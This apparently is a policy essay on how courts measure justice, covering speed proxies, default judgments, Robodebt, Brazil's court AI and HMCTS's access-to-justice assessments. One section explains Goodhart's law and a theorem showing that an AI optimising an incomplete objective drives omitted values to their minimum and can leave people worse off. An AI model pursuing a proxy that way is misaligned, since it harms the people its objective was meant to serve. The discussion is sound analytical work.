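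The graph is the best part of Marassi and colleagues' proposal because it keeps the five scores separate. An evaluator could see that a model was transparent but unusable for deaf people, without the first quality offsetting the second. However, they also want a numerical estimate of a model's overall fairness and don't explain how to combine the five scores into one, which is the weighting problem again. The paper does call for monitoring across demographic groups, which would help reveal differences that averages hide. But it does little to address the other obstacles, since testing a model can't identify the people who never use it, track whether users get a remedy, or show what would have happened without it.

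Most of the scores proposed in the paper describe the model rather than what people can do with it. Criticizing the paper for this is not entirely fair, because it is about whether a model is just, not whether the model helps people get justice. But the capability approach makes the second question hard to avoid. If justice lies in what people can do with a resource, an evaluator has to look at the people.

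The one metric that the paper spells out would assess fairness by checking how well a model can infer personal information about the user, such as gender, from the conversation. The better it can do this, the less fair it would be rated. This makes some sense as a guard against discrimination, but for legal help it would often favour the less helpful model. A tenant who mentions a wheelchair in passing may have a right to adjustments that other tenants don't have, and a good housing adviser would notice and ask.

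## How do speed and cost come to stand in for justice?

Few public bodies would even debate such a metric, because they already have numbers that are easier to collect. A court's case files record when each claim arrived and closed, and its accounts show what the staff and buildings cost. The court can therefore measure speed and cost without running a survey, tracing claimants or asking a lawyer whether the ruling was right.

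These numbers matter because of budgets. A finance ministry that pays for new software wants a return, and it can check a promised saving of £265 million a year against the accounts, but it has no way to check a promise of more lawful decisions. Bad decisions also cost money, but most of that cost falls on someone else. When a tenant loses her home unlawfully, the council's homelessness service or a hospital pays for the consequences. An official who trades accuracy for speed will therefore tend to see only the gain in his own figures.

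AI products are easy to judge by speed, because a supplier can time a task before and after installing one. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) warns courts and law firms against assuming that such systems save time and money. Even a properly measured saving is evidence about the institution's workload, but people can easily start citing it as evidence about justice.

### Clearance rate and disposition time

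Courts in Europe and elsewhere track their caseloads with two standard measures. The clearance rate compares the cases a court resolves in a year with the cases that arrive:

clearance rate = resolved cases ÷ incoming cases × 100

Above 100%, the backlog is shrinking. Disposition time estimates how many days the court would need to clear its remaining cases at its current pace:

disposition time = pending cases at year's end ÷ resolved cases × 365

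Despite its name, disposition time isn't the average length of a case, because a claim that has waited four years counts the same in the pending total as one that arrived yesterday.

Suppose a court starts the year with 5,000 cases, receives 10,000 more and resolves 9,000, leaving 6,000 pending. The other rows of the table show two ways to improve the court's figures.

| | Incoming | Resolved | Pending | Clearance rate | Disposition time |
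|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 90% | 243 days |
| Court closes 2,000 more cases by default judgment | 10,000 | 11,000 | 4,000 | 110% | 133 days |
| A new fee deters 2,000 claimants | 8,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 113% | 162 days |

In the second row, the court rules for 2,000 claimants because the defendants didn't respond. The backlog falls by a third and disposition time nearly halves, though nobody was heard in any of the extra cases. In the third row, the judges do the same work as before. The figures improve because 2,000 people gave up on claiming, the kind of deterrence the Supreme Court found unlawful in *UNISON*.

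The measures are still useful for what they were designed to do. A court manager needs to know whether the backlog is growing, and a clearance rate of 70% for several years is a reliable sign of trouble. But neither number was designed to measure whether the outcomes were lawful. In the previous section's four-stage example, too, more people could pass through a court while fewer received what they were owed.

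### Judgments without a hearing

Debt cases usually end in default judgment. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research charity, reported in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits over the previous decade had ended this way in the places that had data. Fewer than 10% of the defendants had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them did. In England and Wales, default judgments have made up roughly nine in ten county court judgments in recent years, according to the Ministry of Justice's civil statistics. A court officer there can usually enter a default judgment for a fixed sum without a judge considering the merits.

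Many defendants who default owe the money, know it, and see no point in replying. Others never received the papers, didn't understand them, or had a good defence, such as a debt that was too old to enforce or belonged to somebody else. The court records all these cases the same way, so the default rate can't show how many people fall into each group or whether most of the judgments are wrong.

Default cases can also improve a court's figures without affecting other cases. If the invented court in its ordinary year received another 5,000 debt claims and closed them all by default, its clearance rate would rise from 90% to 93% and its disposition time would fall from 243 days to 156. The 6,000 people in the queue would not get a hearing any sooner. This matters more as software makes it cheaper for creditors to file claims in bulk.

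### What theory predicts about targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to control something. People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean the wider idea that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

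The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a ministry rewards its fastest courts, believing they are the best. A court's speed depends partly on how well it works and partly on luck, such as getting unusually simple cases, so the fastest courts will tend to be lucky as well as good. If quality and luck are independent, follow a bell curve and vary equally, a court 20 points above average for speed will on average be only 10 points above average for quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

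The extremal variant of Goodhart's law appears when a measure goes beyond the range in which people observed it. Among courts that take between 200 and 400 days to resolve a case, the faster ones may well be better run. That tells us little about a court that takes ten days, which may be that fast only because it refuses to hear witnesses.

In the causal variant, the person in charge improves the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Speed and care might go together in courts because good staffing produces both. A ministry that orders courts to work faster without hiring anyone shouldn't expect them to become more careful too. In the crudest form, the ministry counts a case as resolved when a clerk has only moved it to another list.

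The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. If a judge's promotion depends on her clearance rate, she has a reason to take easy cases first and leave difficult ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

How much harm a proxy does depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a proxy as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect, and choosing high scores is still worthwhile. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result. Hurried judges probably make scattered errors,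 which would partly cancel out. An automated system that applies one mistake to every file could plausibly produce very large discrepancies.

### When an objective leaves something out

A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses this more directly, because it concerns objectives that omit something people value. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so she can't have the maximum of all of them. She gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise that objective as far as possible.

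The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so it wouldn't have settled yet. This alone isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable.

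By the main theorem, the robot will eventually push the person's overall value below any chosen level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (Formally, the possible states that reach any given level of value form a compact set.) This happens, for instance, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it takes. Second, at least one attribute the person didn't mention must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the person mentioned and however the robot goes about its work.

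A simplified example shows the mechanism. A court has one score for speed and one for care, each from 0 to 10, and its value to the public is the sum of the two. Its resources are limited, so speed² + care² can't exceed 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same form of limit in their example of a website that recommends content, but with four attributes instead of two.

| | Speed | Care | Value |
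|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, careful court at the start | 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Balanced court | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Speed at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Speed at its maximum when care can't fall below 5 | 8.7 | 5 | 13.7 |

A manager whose only objective is speed at first improves the court's value to the public from 11.8 to 14.1. An evaluator who looked at that point would report that speed was an excellent target. But as the manager keeps pursuing speed, the value falls to 10, lower than where it started. In the last row, where a rule protects care, the same manager leaves the public better off than at the start.

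Real courts only partly meet the theorem's conditions. Their resources are certainly limited, since an hour a judge spends on one case isn't available for another. Software can free up hours, but a manager who gets credit only for speed has no reason to spend them on care. Diminishing returns are also plausible, because cutting a wait from two years to one helps people more than cutting it from two weeks to one.

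How far the missing attributes can fall depends on the law. Rules about serving papers, duties to give reasons and rights of appeal act like the floor in the last row. They work well when both sides have lawyers, but they protect much less in a debt case, where a defendant who never saw the claim is unlikely to appeal and a default judgment is made without a hearing.

Courts differ most from the model in how they pursue a target. The robot has one fixed objective and never stops pursuing it. Ministers change targets every few years, judges ignore some of them, and few managers are single-minded. The theorem also describes the eventual outcome but not its timing, so it doesn't prove that a court with a speed target will get worse. Still, it is a reason to worry more about a target when software pursues it than when officials do, and to check the floors before switching the software on.

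Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain on the objective is a real gain if the robot must leave unchanged every attribute the objective doesn't mention. They also prove that people can instead keep revising the objective as the world changes, as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change things faster than people can react.

### The quarrel over efficiency

Byrom thinks that legal technology already substitutes speed and cost for justice. Drawing on a 2017 article by Ayelet Sela, she argues that two ideas dominate the field: an "efficiency" paradigm, and the view that technology should get parties to an acceptable solution whether or not it promotes justice more widely. Governments short of money have adopted both, especially for cases they describe as high-volume and low-value. Insurers already use software that predicts the outcome of a claim to settle it sooner.

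Byrom relies mainly on Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, who said in a March 2022 lecture that people with small claims often care more about speed than about a robust result. Byrom quotes him accurately, but Vos narrowed the remark when challenged. McKinney's *Master of the Rolls clarifies comments* reports that Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, questioned him that night about his "fast food approach". She said that in her experience of the county court, "the smaller the case, the more the parties care desperately" about getting the right answer. Vos replied that he had meant disputes over tiny sums on eBay, not small claims taken to the county court, where the limit is £10,000.

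That makes his position much easier to defend. In a separate speech, Vos said that AI resolves 60 million small disputes a year on eBay (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2022), and few people would say that each one should go before a judge. He was also more cautious about AI in more serious cases than the remark suggests. Legal Futures reports in *Vos: People with small claims want speed more than justice* that he thought the public would have confidence in AI decisions as long as people knew which decisions a machine was making and could ultimately question them before a human judge.

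But the clarification came in a question-and-answer session, and the published lecture still says "small claims". Anyone who designs a system from the published text will apply a standard meant for eBay refunds to a tenant's deposit. Vos's safeguard also has a gap. People have to know that a decision is wrong before they can question it, and they need time and confidence to do so, which many people in high-volume cases lack.

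Speed matters because people can lose their rights through delay alone. A worker who is owed £2,000 may accept £800 today because she has rent to pay and can't wait a year for the full amount. A slow court therefore lowers the value of her claim, even if it would have decided the case correctly. The side that can wait gains from every month of delay. Expense can also deprive people of their rights, since a lawful claim for £300 is worthless to someone who would have to spend £400 to pursue it.

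When a court has too few judges, giving each case unlimited attention can also leave the people at the back of the queue without a hearing. Any study of how well the court treats the people it hears will miss them. Vos has also made a version of this argument. New Law Journal's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary publishes speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2023) reported his aim of resolving disputes quickly and affordably, given the economic and psychological harm of leaving them unresolved.

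The Ishaks' case supports him. If a court had been able to conclude their claim in July 2020, five months before Awaab died, the landlord would have lost its excuse for putting off repairs. A quick decision would have given the family most of what justice required.

This is a convincing argument for including speed in the definition, and Byrom's definition can mostly accommodate it. She notes that the human rights treaties behind her four elements also emphasise timeliness, and Article 6 of the European Convention guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time". The public also appears to want timeliness alongside those elements. In polling Ipsos carried out for her in 2022, 56% of people were comfortable with using court data to improve how courts are run, and 10% were uncomfortable. People in the discussion groups were keen to see the backlog fall, but not if that meant worse decisions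 or so much automation that vulnerable people suffered.

However, the argument supports a particular kind of speed. The worker and the Ishaks needed less time between the start of the problem and the remedy. Clearance rate and disposition time cover only the period from filing to closure, so they leave out the months before a claim and the months after a judgment that nobody obeys. A quick unlawful decision also improves these measures as much as a quick lawful one. In ODR.info's *Rethinking*, Chris Draper similarly argues that technology that speeds up an unjust process delivers injustice sooner. He proposes deploying resources to minimise "the reduction of equitable access to future opportunities". This is a more humane target than disposition time, but a court would struggle to calculate it.

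### Brazil's Supreme Federal Court

Brazil shows how strong the pressure for speed can be and how little evidence there is about what AI contributes. The country's courts had 75,011,830 cases pending at the start of 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário*. Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Federal Court and the National Justice Council, said this is about one case for every two voters. Nogueira (2026), in *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025*, reports record productivity in 2025, with 40.7 million new cases and 44.5 million closed, a clearance rate of about 109%. Together, the two sources imply a disposition time of around 615 days.

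Fachin cited the 75 million at the launch of Atalaia, an AI platform from the National Justice Council that will search for abusive and artificial litigation across the country. He stressed that judges would still make the decisions. Lawyers filing invented claims in bulk are a real problem, but thousands of similar claims against one bank may also mean that the bank has overcharged thousands of people. If managers judged a system by the number of cases it removed, removing valid claims would count as much as removing invented ones.

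The Supreme Federal Court has used AI for longer. Its best-known system, Victor, dates from 2017 and sorts incoming appeals by whether they raise an issue of "general repercussion", meaning one that matters beyond the parties. This helps staff decide whether the court should hear an appeal or send it back to a lower court. Ferari, in *Victor*, gives the often-repeated claim that the system cut the initial analysis of a case from 40 minutes to a few seconds.

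The court's backlog fell from a peak of 150,001 cases in 2006 to 45,245 in 2017 and 21,062 at the end of 2025, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF fecha 2025 com o menor volume de processos em duas décadas* (2026). About 81% of the total fall had happened by 2017, too early for Victor to have caused it. The newspaper attributes the fall to legal reform, above all the general repercussion rule, which took effect in 2007 and lets the court decline appeals that don't raise a wider issue. Justice Flávio Dino argues that small legal changes could achieve still more without machines that judge. He regards the mass use of AI in the courts, even under supervision, as a denial of the limits on power that a constitution exists to impose.

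The backlog more than halved again between 2017 and 2025. AI may have helped, but we can't tell from the totals alone because the reforms were still in effect over the same years. The backlog also shrank partly because the court now declines to hear some appeals. Declining appeals is reasonable for a constitutional court, whose main job is to settle questions of law for everyone, but it doesn't give more people a decision.

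Research on the court's systems hasn't filled the gap. Sousa (2020) studied the court as a case of AI and procedural speed, and called for quantitative work before anyone generalised about the effect. Coelho concluded that Victor had significantly improved speed and efficiency, but also that outsiders can't check how often it sorts an appeal wrongly, because the court doesn't publish the system's inferences. That error rate matters much more than the 40 minutes to a person whose appeal is sent back to a lower court by mistake.

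Macedo traces the court's move from Victor and two later classification systems, VitórIA and RAFA 2030, to MARIA, a generative tool that drafts judicial texts. The newest evaluation, *Modelos de linguagem generativas e a prática decisória no STF* (Gonçalves, 2026), therefore compares decisions and examines the reliability of the procedure. Reliability is a better subject than minutes saved, because a tool that drafts rulings can affect whether they follow the law. But the evaluation does not show whether the people in the cases received what the court ordered.

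### Robodebt

The Australian government pursued a savings target through a scheme that affected several hundred thousand people. Critics named it Robodebt, though it used rule-based automation rather than machine learning. The software compared two sets of records, divided one number by another and sent letters. Most of what follows comes from the court cases and the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

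Australians on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had a record of what employers had paid each person over the year. When the reported earnings didn't match that record, staff at the Department of Human Services would investigate, sometimes by asking the employer for payslips. They managed about 20,000 of these checks a year. In its May 2015 budget, the government announced measures against overpayment that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and automating the checks was central to them.

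A shortcut called income averaging made this possible. If the tax record showed only a yearly total, the software divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, lost her job, and earned nothing in the next 13. She claimed benefits only after the job ended, and she correctly reported that she had no earnings. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight, so the software would flag A$500 in unreported earnings for every fortnight in which she received benefits.

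In a simplified version of her case, the benefit was A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (The real rates were different and changed over time.) She was entitled to the full A$600 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or A$7,800 in total. Averaging would assign her earnings of A$500 in each of those fortnights, which would cut her entitlement by A$175 a fortnight, and the department would demand A$2,275 that she did not owe. Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady income, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have one.

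Officials had used averages before, but less often and usually alongside other evidence. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. By law, the department had to establish that a person owed money, but under Robodebt it sent people a notice of the discrepancy and left them to disprove it, often with payslips from several years earlier. If they couldn't find the payslips, or never received the notice because they had moved, the software used the average. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as its staff had previously handled in a year.

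Requiring proof of each debt had been the minimum safeguard for people who owed nothing, but it was also the main expense limiting how much money the department could recover. A manager with a savings target would see it only as an expense. After the requirement ended, a false debt added as much to the projected savings as a real one, so the figure everyone was watching couldn't show that some debts were false.

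Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The officials' fault went beyond choosing a bad measure. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, and the proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. No target required these omissions. But the savings do help explain why so few people inside government wanted to ask whether the scheme was lawful.

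Some recipients did get a lawful decision by appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members repeatedly held that an average didn't prove a debt. The department generally accepted the result for the person who had appealed, didn't contest it at a higher level, where the ruling would have been public, and kept averaging everyone else's income. Those appellants arguably had all four of Byrom's elements, but hundreds of thousands of people in the same position had none, which is why her definition covers all cases.

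In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had claimed from one recipient, Deanna Amato, was not valid. In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

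Refunds could not undo all the harm. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The scheme also failed in its aim of saving money. Her report puts the savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running and then unwinding the scheme at about A$971 million, not including the 2025 settlement.

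## How did a court service turn a definition into indicators?

The English court programme had a savings target too, but it also had to account for its effects on access to justice and fairness. In 2018 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, told HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), an agency of the Ministry of Justice, to explain how it would evaluate those effects, particularly for vulnerable people. Over the next five years HMCTS turned Byrom's four elements into a set of indicators and began publishing the results. It believes few other countries, if any, assess their courts this way.

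### From the workshops to a list of data

Byrom joined HMCTS on secondment in October 2018, working four days a week for three months. She was unpaid, and HMCTS agreed that her findings would be published whether or not it acted on them. Before the two workshops on the four elements, held that October and November, she reviewed how online courts around the world measured their success. Most counted lower costs, faster resolution, fewer hearings, more settlements, higher caseloads or satisfied users as success. In *Digital Justice*, Byrom (2019) calls these measures useful but notes that they don't clearly match what the case law means by access to justice.

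She made 29 recommendations, many of them about what data HMCTS should record. She recommended that it collect 13 facts about each user, including age, disability, income, education, race, whether English is a foreign language, and any fear or distress about the case. She also recommended that it consider giving each person a unique identifier, so that analysts could follow people rather than cases, but only after taking advice on privacy and testing whether the public would accept it.

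For the first element, access to the formal legal system, she wanted to know who starts and who defends claims, online and on paper, and how much effort this takes. The workshop participants suspected that an online form might save work for companies that sue people and create work for the people they sue.

For hearings, she wanted HMCTS to replace its satisfaction survey with established questions about procedural fairness. She also wanted evaluators to read or watch online proceedings and assess their fairness, because people who know little law are the easiest to exploit when fairness is measured only by their own impressions. For decisions, she thought HMCTS should record which people and cases reach a judge. For remedies, it should record whether winners have to apply for enforcement, how long enforcement takes, and whether people comply with settlements as readily as with judgments.

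### Seventeen questions

HMCTS published its framework and first four assessments in November 2023, as *Assessing Access to Justice in HMCTS Services*. The framework has 17 questions under the four elements. HMCTS (2023) matched measures, indicators and data sources to the questions, but the published annex lists only the questions, so the framework is easiest to understand from what the assessments used. The table shows one question for each element.

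| Element | One of HMCTS's questions | Data in the first four assessments | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal legal system | Is the volume and profile of users broadly as expected? | Users' postcodes and characteristics, compared with the population or with people eligible to appeal | A measure of who needs a divorce or a money claim |
| Hearing | Is the process fair, and what is the user experience? | Travel times, requests for adjustments, surveys mostly about applying | Whether people thought the process was fair, or whether it was |
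| Decision | How long does it take to get one? | Dates in case records, split by users' characteristics | Reliable times for groups that rarely answer the questions about themselves |
| Remedy | What proportion of people who file a claim secure the remedy? | For probate, the share of grants reissued or withdrawn | Whether losing parties in money claims paid |

HMCTS has the most data on entry and the time to a decision, which its digital systems record automatically. It has little data on fairness at hearings and almost none on remedies, except in probate and divorce, where the final order gives applicants most of what they want.

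The third element also changed when HMCTS turned the definition into questions. Byrom's definition requires "a decision in accordance with law", but the heading in HMCTS's annex is only "Access to a decision". The four questions under it cover how long a decision takes, who gets one, what type it is and what the experience is like, but not whether the decision was legally correct.

HMCTS is only partly responsible for this. Byrom's own data recommendations for the third element concern which people get a decision, and assessing judges' decisions would be sensitive for an agency that answers partly to a government minister. Independent lawyers could review a sample of files instead. Without a check of this kind, a tribunal that made wrong decisions promptly, and equally often for everyone, would score well on this element.

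### Probate, step by step

HMCTS chose probate, the process that gives someone legal authority to deal with a dead person's estate, as the pilot. Caseworkers "stop" an application when they need something more from the applicant or another body, and HMCTS used these stops as a proxy for delay. For the second half of 2020, it analysed online applications from people without a lawyer. Of these, 63% went through with no stop. Nine in ten applications without a stop finished within 5 weeks, compared with 12 weeks for those with at least one stop.

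It found that 64% of white applicants had no stop, compared with 50% of ethnic minority applicants. It found no such difference by sex or disability, and only a minor one by age. In data up to April 2022, some of the gap came from stops over the dead person's name, which affected 5.6% of ethnic minority applicants and 1.5% of white applicants, and stops over the will, which affected 22% and 15% respectively.

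To find out why, HMCTS examined a random sample of 60 cases with these kinds of stop, all from ethnic minority applicants, and did research with caseworkers. If the name on the application differs from the name in the will, the caseworker has to stop the case unless the applicant has added the will's version as an alias. Ethnic minority applicants often gave a westernised form of the name or left out a religious name that was in the will. Many people didn't know about the alias rule. HMCTS began rewriting the guidance and redesigning the question. In its next report, HMCTS (2024) saw early signs that the gap was narrowing, but said it couldn't be confident until more cases had finished in early 2025.

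This is the best part of the assessments, because an indicator showed a difference and people then read the files and found a cause that the service could remove. Nobody had meant to treat these families worse. The same rule applied to everyone, but it suited people whose names appear in one form on every document.

The percentages are less certain than the explanation for them, because only about half of online applicants without a lawyer answered the questions about their characteristics. If half of each group answered, the true share of ethnic minority applicants with no stop could be anywhere from 25%, if everyone who didn't answer had a stop, to 75%, if none of them did. The range for white applicants would be 32% to 82%. The real figures are very unlikely to be at these extremes, but people who struggle with a form may also skip its optional questions. The sample of files is therefore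 important evidence in its own right, because it shows how the difference arises.

The figures also cover a minority of applicants. Solicitors handle 60% of probate cases, so people without a solicitor who had answered the questions made up at most about a fifth of all applicants. Excluding paper applications lowers that share further. About one in six users applies on paper, and these users tend to be older and their cases take longer.

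HMCTS also suspected that probate applicants with small estates were paying for solicitors they didn't need, so in December 2021 it added links to advice on when a solicitor is useful. Among estates worth less than £50,000, the share of people applying for themselves then rose from about 60% to 70%. (The 2024 report gives the rise as 60% to 75%.) But in January 2022 the government simplified inheritance tax and began charging everyone the same fee, whether or not they used a solicitor. With three changes in two months, nobody can tell from the totals how much the guidance contributed, and HMCTS acknowledges in the report that it can't attribute the rise to guidance alone. In a blog post announcing the assessments, HMCTS (2023) said that more people were applying without a lawyer "partly because of improved guidance", which may well be true but isn't shown by the data.

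HMCTS also calls the rise an improvement in access to justice, which doesn't follow. Some of the people it interviewed thought their solicitor had been poor value, but others had gone without one and regretted it because the process was complex and slow. To know whether the rise was good, someone would have to check whether the extra people who applied for themselves dealt with the estates correctly.

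HMCTS recognises that a decision in probate is different from a remedy. A family may be unable to inherit if the grant contains an error. About 2% of grants were reissued and 1% withdrawn, some for harmless reasons such as a request for extra copies. HMCTS decided to investigate if either figure passed 3%. By setting the limit just above the current rates, it treated those rates as acceptable before anyone knew what caused them. To its credit, HMCTS started research in 2024 because both figures were around 2% or more.

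### Benefits, divorce and money claims

The benefits assessment has the strongest evidence about entry, because HMCTS could estimate who might have appealed. HMCTS compared the neighbourhoods of people eligible to appeal over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, with those of people who did appeal. Each type of neighbourhood's share differed by no more than two percentage points between the two groups. HMCTS reasonably concludes that this suggests no large barrier affects some areas more than others. But people count as eligible only after they have asked the benefits department to reconsider its decision, so both groups exclude anyone who gave up at the first refusal.

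Across all the benefits the tribunal covers, 35% of appeals lodged between March and August 2021 succeeded at a hearing, and another 34% ended because the other side, usually the department, conceded, so roughly seven in ten appellants won. HMCTS lists this success rate as a possible barrier because these people should have had the right decision earlier, but says the tribunal can do little about it. The tribunal aimed to clear 75% of cases within 16 weeks and cleared 59%.

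In divorce, 91% of white applicants who applied online without a lawyer had reached the final decree when HMCTS checked, compared with 83% of ethnic minority applicants. Names were again part of the reason. Other causes were foreign marriage certificates that gave several dates or no precise location, and a requirement to upload certified translations, which more than half of the applicants who had to do it got wrong at the first attempt. Applying on paper was a bigger problem for anyone who did it. Under the old fault-based law, paper divorces took over 90 weeks on average, compared with about 23 for digital ones.

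HMCTS reports that lawyers are also becoming less common in divorce. At least one side had a lawyer in 50–59% of cases in 2018, compared with an average of 28% after no-fault divorce began in 2022. HMCTS treats the fall as a positive indicator because it suggests a simpler service. But the fall could mean either that people no longer need help or that they still need it and go without, and the indicator doesn't show which. Byrom recommended that HMCTS track legal representation in case online processes discouraged people from getting it. This may have happened in a pilot of criminal hearings by video, where fewer defendants than expected had a lawyer. The research on divorcing couples and pensions is another reason for caution.

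The money claims assessment is the weakest. HMCTS explains that parties often settle without telling the court, so a large share of cases have no known outcome. In the cases it studied, from September 2020 to January 2021, 70% of defendants made no formal response. HMCTS reports that claimants and "engaged defendants" resemble the wider population, but this comparison leaves out the defendants most likely to lose without being heard.

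Among claimants who gave their ethnicity, the median time to a default judgment was 23 days for both white and ethnic minority claimants. This is a good result by the equal-experience standard, though it doesn't measure the defendant's experience. But ethnic minority claimants waited an average of 37 days longer than white claimants for a first full hearing.

HMCTS followed up both findings. By December 2024 it had traced the hearing gap to slow courts, most of them in London and the South East, where more ethnic minority people live. It had also interviewed defendants, including some who had never responded to the claim against them. Some couldn't pay and saw no point in answering, and some were in the middle of a crisis and missed the deadline. Some had received so many threats of court action that they mistook the claim for another threat. Others heard nothing from HMCTS until the judgment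 arrived.

### The assessments of December 2024

The 2024 report added assessments of immigration and asylum appeals and of the Single Justice Service, in which one magistrate decides minor criminal cases using only written documents. HMCTS had hoped to complete up to six more assessments over two years, but had added only these two by September 2025.

Too few asylum appellants had answered the questions about themselves to analyse, so HMCTS compared cases by other facts, such as nationality, age, sex and whether the person had a lawyer. The median appeal took 39 weeks, and HMCTS found little or no difference in duration by most of these facts. It wrote that this "could be interpreted as positive evidence of access to justice". Duration did vary by hearing centre, with oral appeals taking an average of 305 days in Birmingham and 202 in Bradford.

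HMCTS found that few defendants take part in the Single Justice Service. Only 8% of people prosecuted by Merseyrail, a train operator in Liverpool, entered a plea, and only 21% of those prosecuted by the vehicle licensing agency did. The rate was generally lower in poorer neighbourhoods. HMCTS treats low participation as the service's main barrier. Yet it cites as evidence of access to justice that most cases from prosecutors other than the police finish quickly, including those in which the defendant never responds.

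HMCTS also notes that it completed the assessment before it learned that several train companies had used this procedure for some offences where the law didn't allow it. In August 2024 the chief magistrate declared test cases void, and about 74,000 prosecutions stood to be quashed. This was a clear failure of the third element, but HMCTS's questions about decisions would not have revealed it because they concern speed, type and experience.

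### Does an equal experience mean access to justice?

All six assessments treat "a uniform experience for all", with no variation between groups in outcomes or timeliness, as a positive indicator of access to justice. This principle has clear merit because Byrom's definition requires access on an equal basis, equality law requires public bodies to look for differences between groups, and comparing groups doesn't require an agreed standard of good service. For example, it was possible to see that probate took longer for some families without deciding how long it should take.

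Three invented courts show that this last advantage is also the weakness. In the second and third courts, a simple case normally takes 5 weeks and a complex one takes 12.

| Court | Average wait, group A | Average wait, group B | Result of an equality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits more than a year | 60 weeks | 60 weeks | Passes |
| Same treatment, but 80% of A's cases are simple and 50% of B's | 6.4 weeks | 8.5 weeks | Fails |
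| 50% of A's cases are simple and 80% of B's, but B's simple cases take 7.5 weeks and its complex ones 12.5 | 8.5 weeks | 8.5 weeks | Passes |

The first court serves everyone badly. The second treats like cases alike, but its averages differ because the groups bring different cases. The third takes longer over group B's cases than over other cases of the same kind, but the averages don't show it.

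The same applies to outcomes. HMCTS found no evidence that success in disability benefit appeals varied by ethnicity, main language, religion, sex or sexual orientation, and interpreted this as equal outcomes. But if the department wrongly refused one group more often in the first place, that group's appeals should succeed more often, so equal success rates would be a bad sign. Real differences are also hard to detect when a group is small. In one comparison of waiting times in North West England, only 35 appellants had a main language other than English or Welsh.

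The obvious fix for the second and third courts is to compare similar cases, and HMCTS did this by comparing appellants within the same region. Benefits appeals with a hearing took an average of 83 days in Scotland and 169 in North West England, so analysts had to separate the effect of ethnicity from that of region. An ethnic gap remained in several regions, including London, where white appellants waited 149 days on average and ethnic minority appellants waited 165.

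But somebody has to decide which differences between cases are legitimate, and probate shows how hard this can be. HMCTS concluded that ethnic minority applicants' cases were more often difficult to process, but the service itself caused part of that difficulty. If analysts had adjusted for difficulty at the start, much of the gap would have disappeared from the figures, along with the reason to examine how the form handled names. The regional explanation for slow money claims has a similar limit, because a claimant in London still waits longer even if everyone else there does too. HMCTS sensibly treated the effect on ethnic minority claimants as a further reason to fix the slow courts.

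HMCTS doesn't rely on the equality check alone. It says a difference "could suggest" a barrier and needs further investigation. Its definition of a barrier also covers a service that misses a target and a problem someone suspects for other reasons. A court where everyone waited 60 weeks could be identified under this definition, as the benefits tribunal was when it missed its 16-week aim. But the targets concern time, and there is no minimum for lawful decisions or remedies obtained, so a service that was uniformly poor at those could still pass.

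HMCTS acknowledges gaps in its evidence on paper users, on what happens to people after they apply, and on "fairness, trust, confidence and motivation", which it calls critical to understanding access to justice. The satisfaction surveys don't fill these gaps. Only 2% of divorce users and 4% of money claims users completed the exit survey, and HMCTS warns against generalising from the results.

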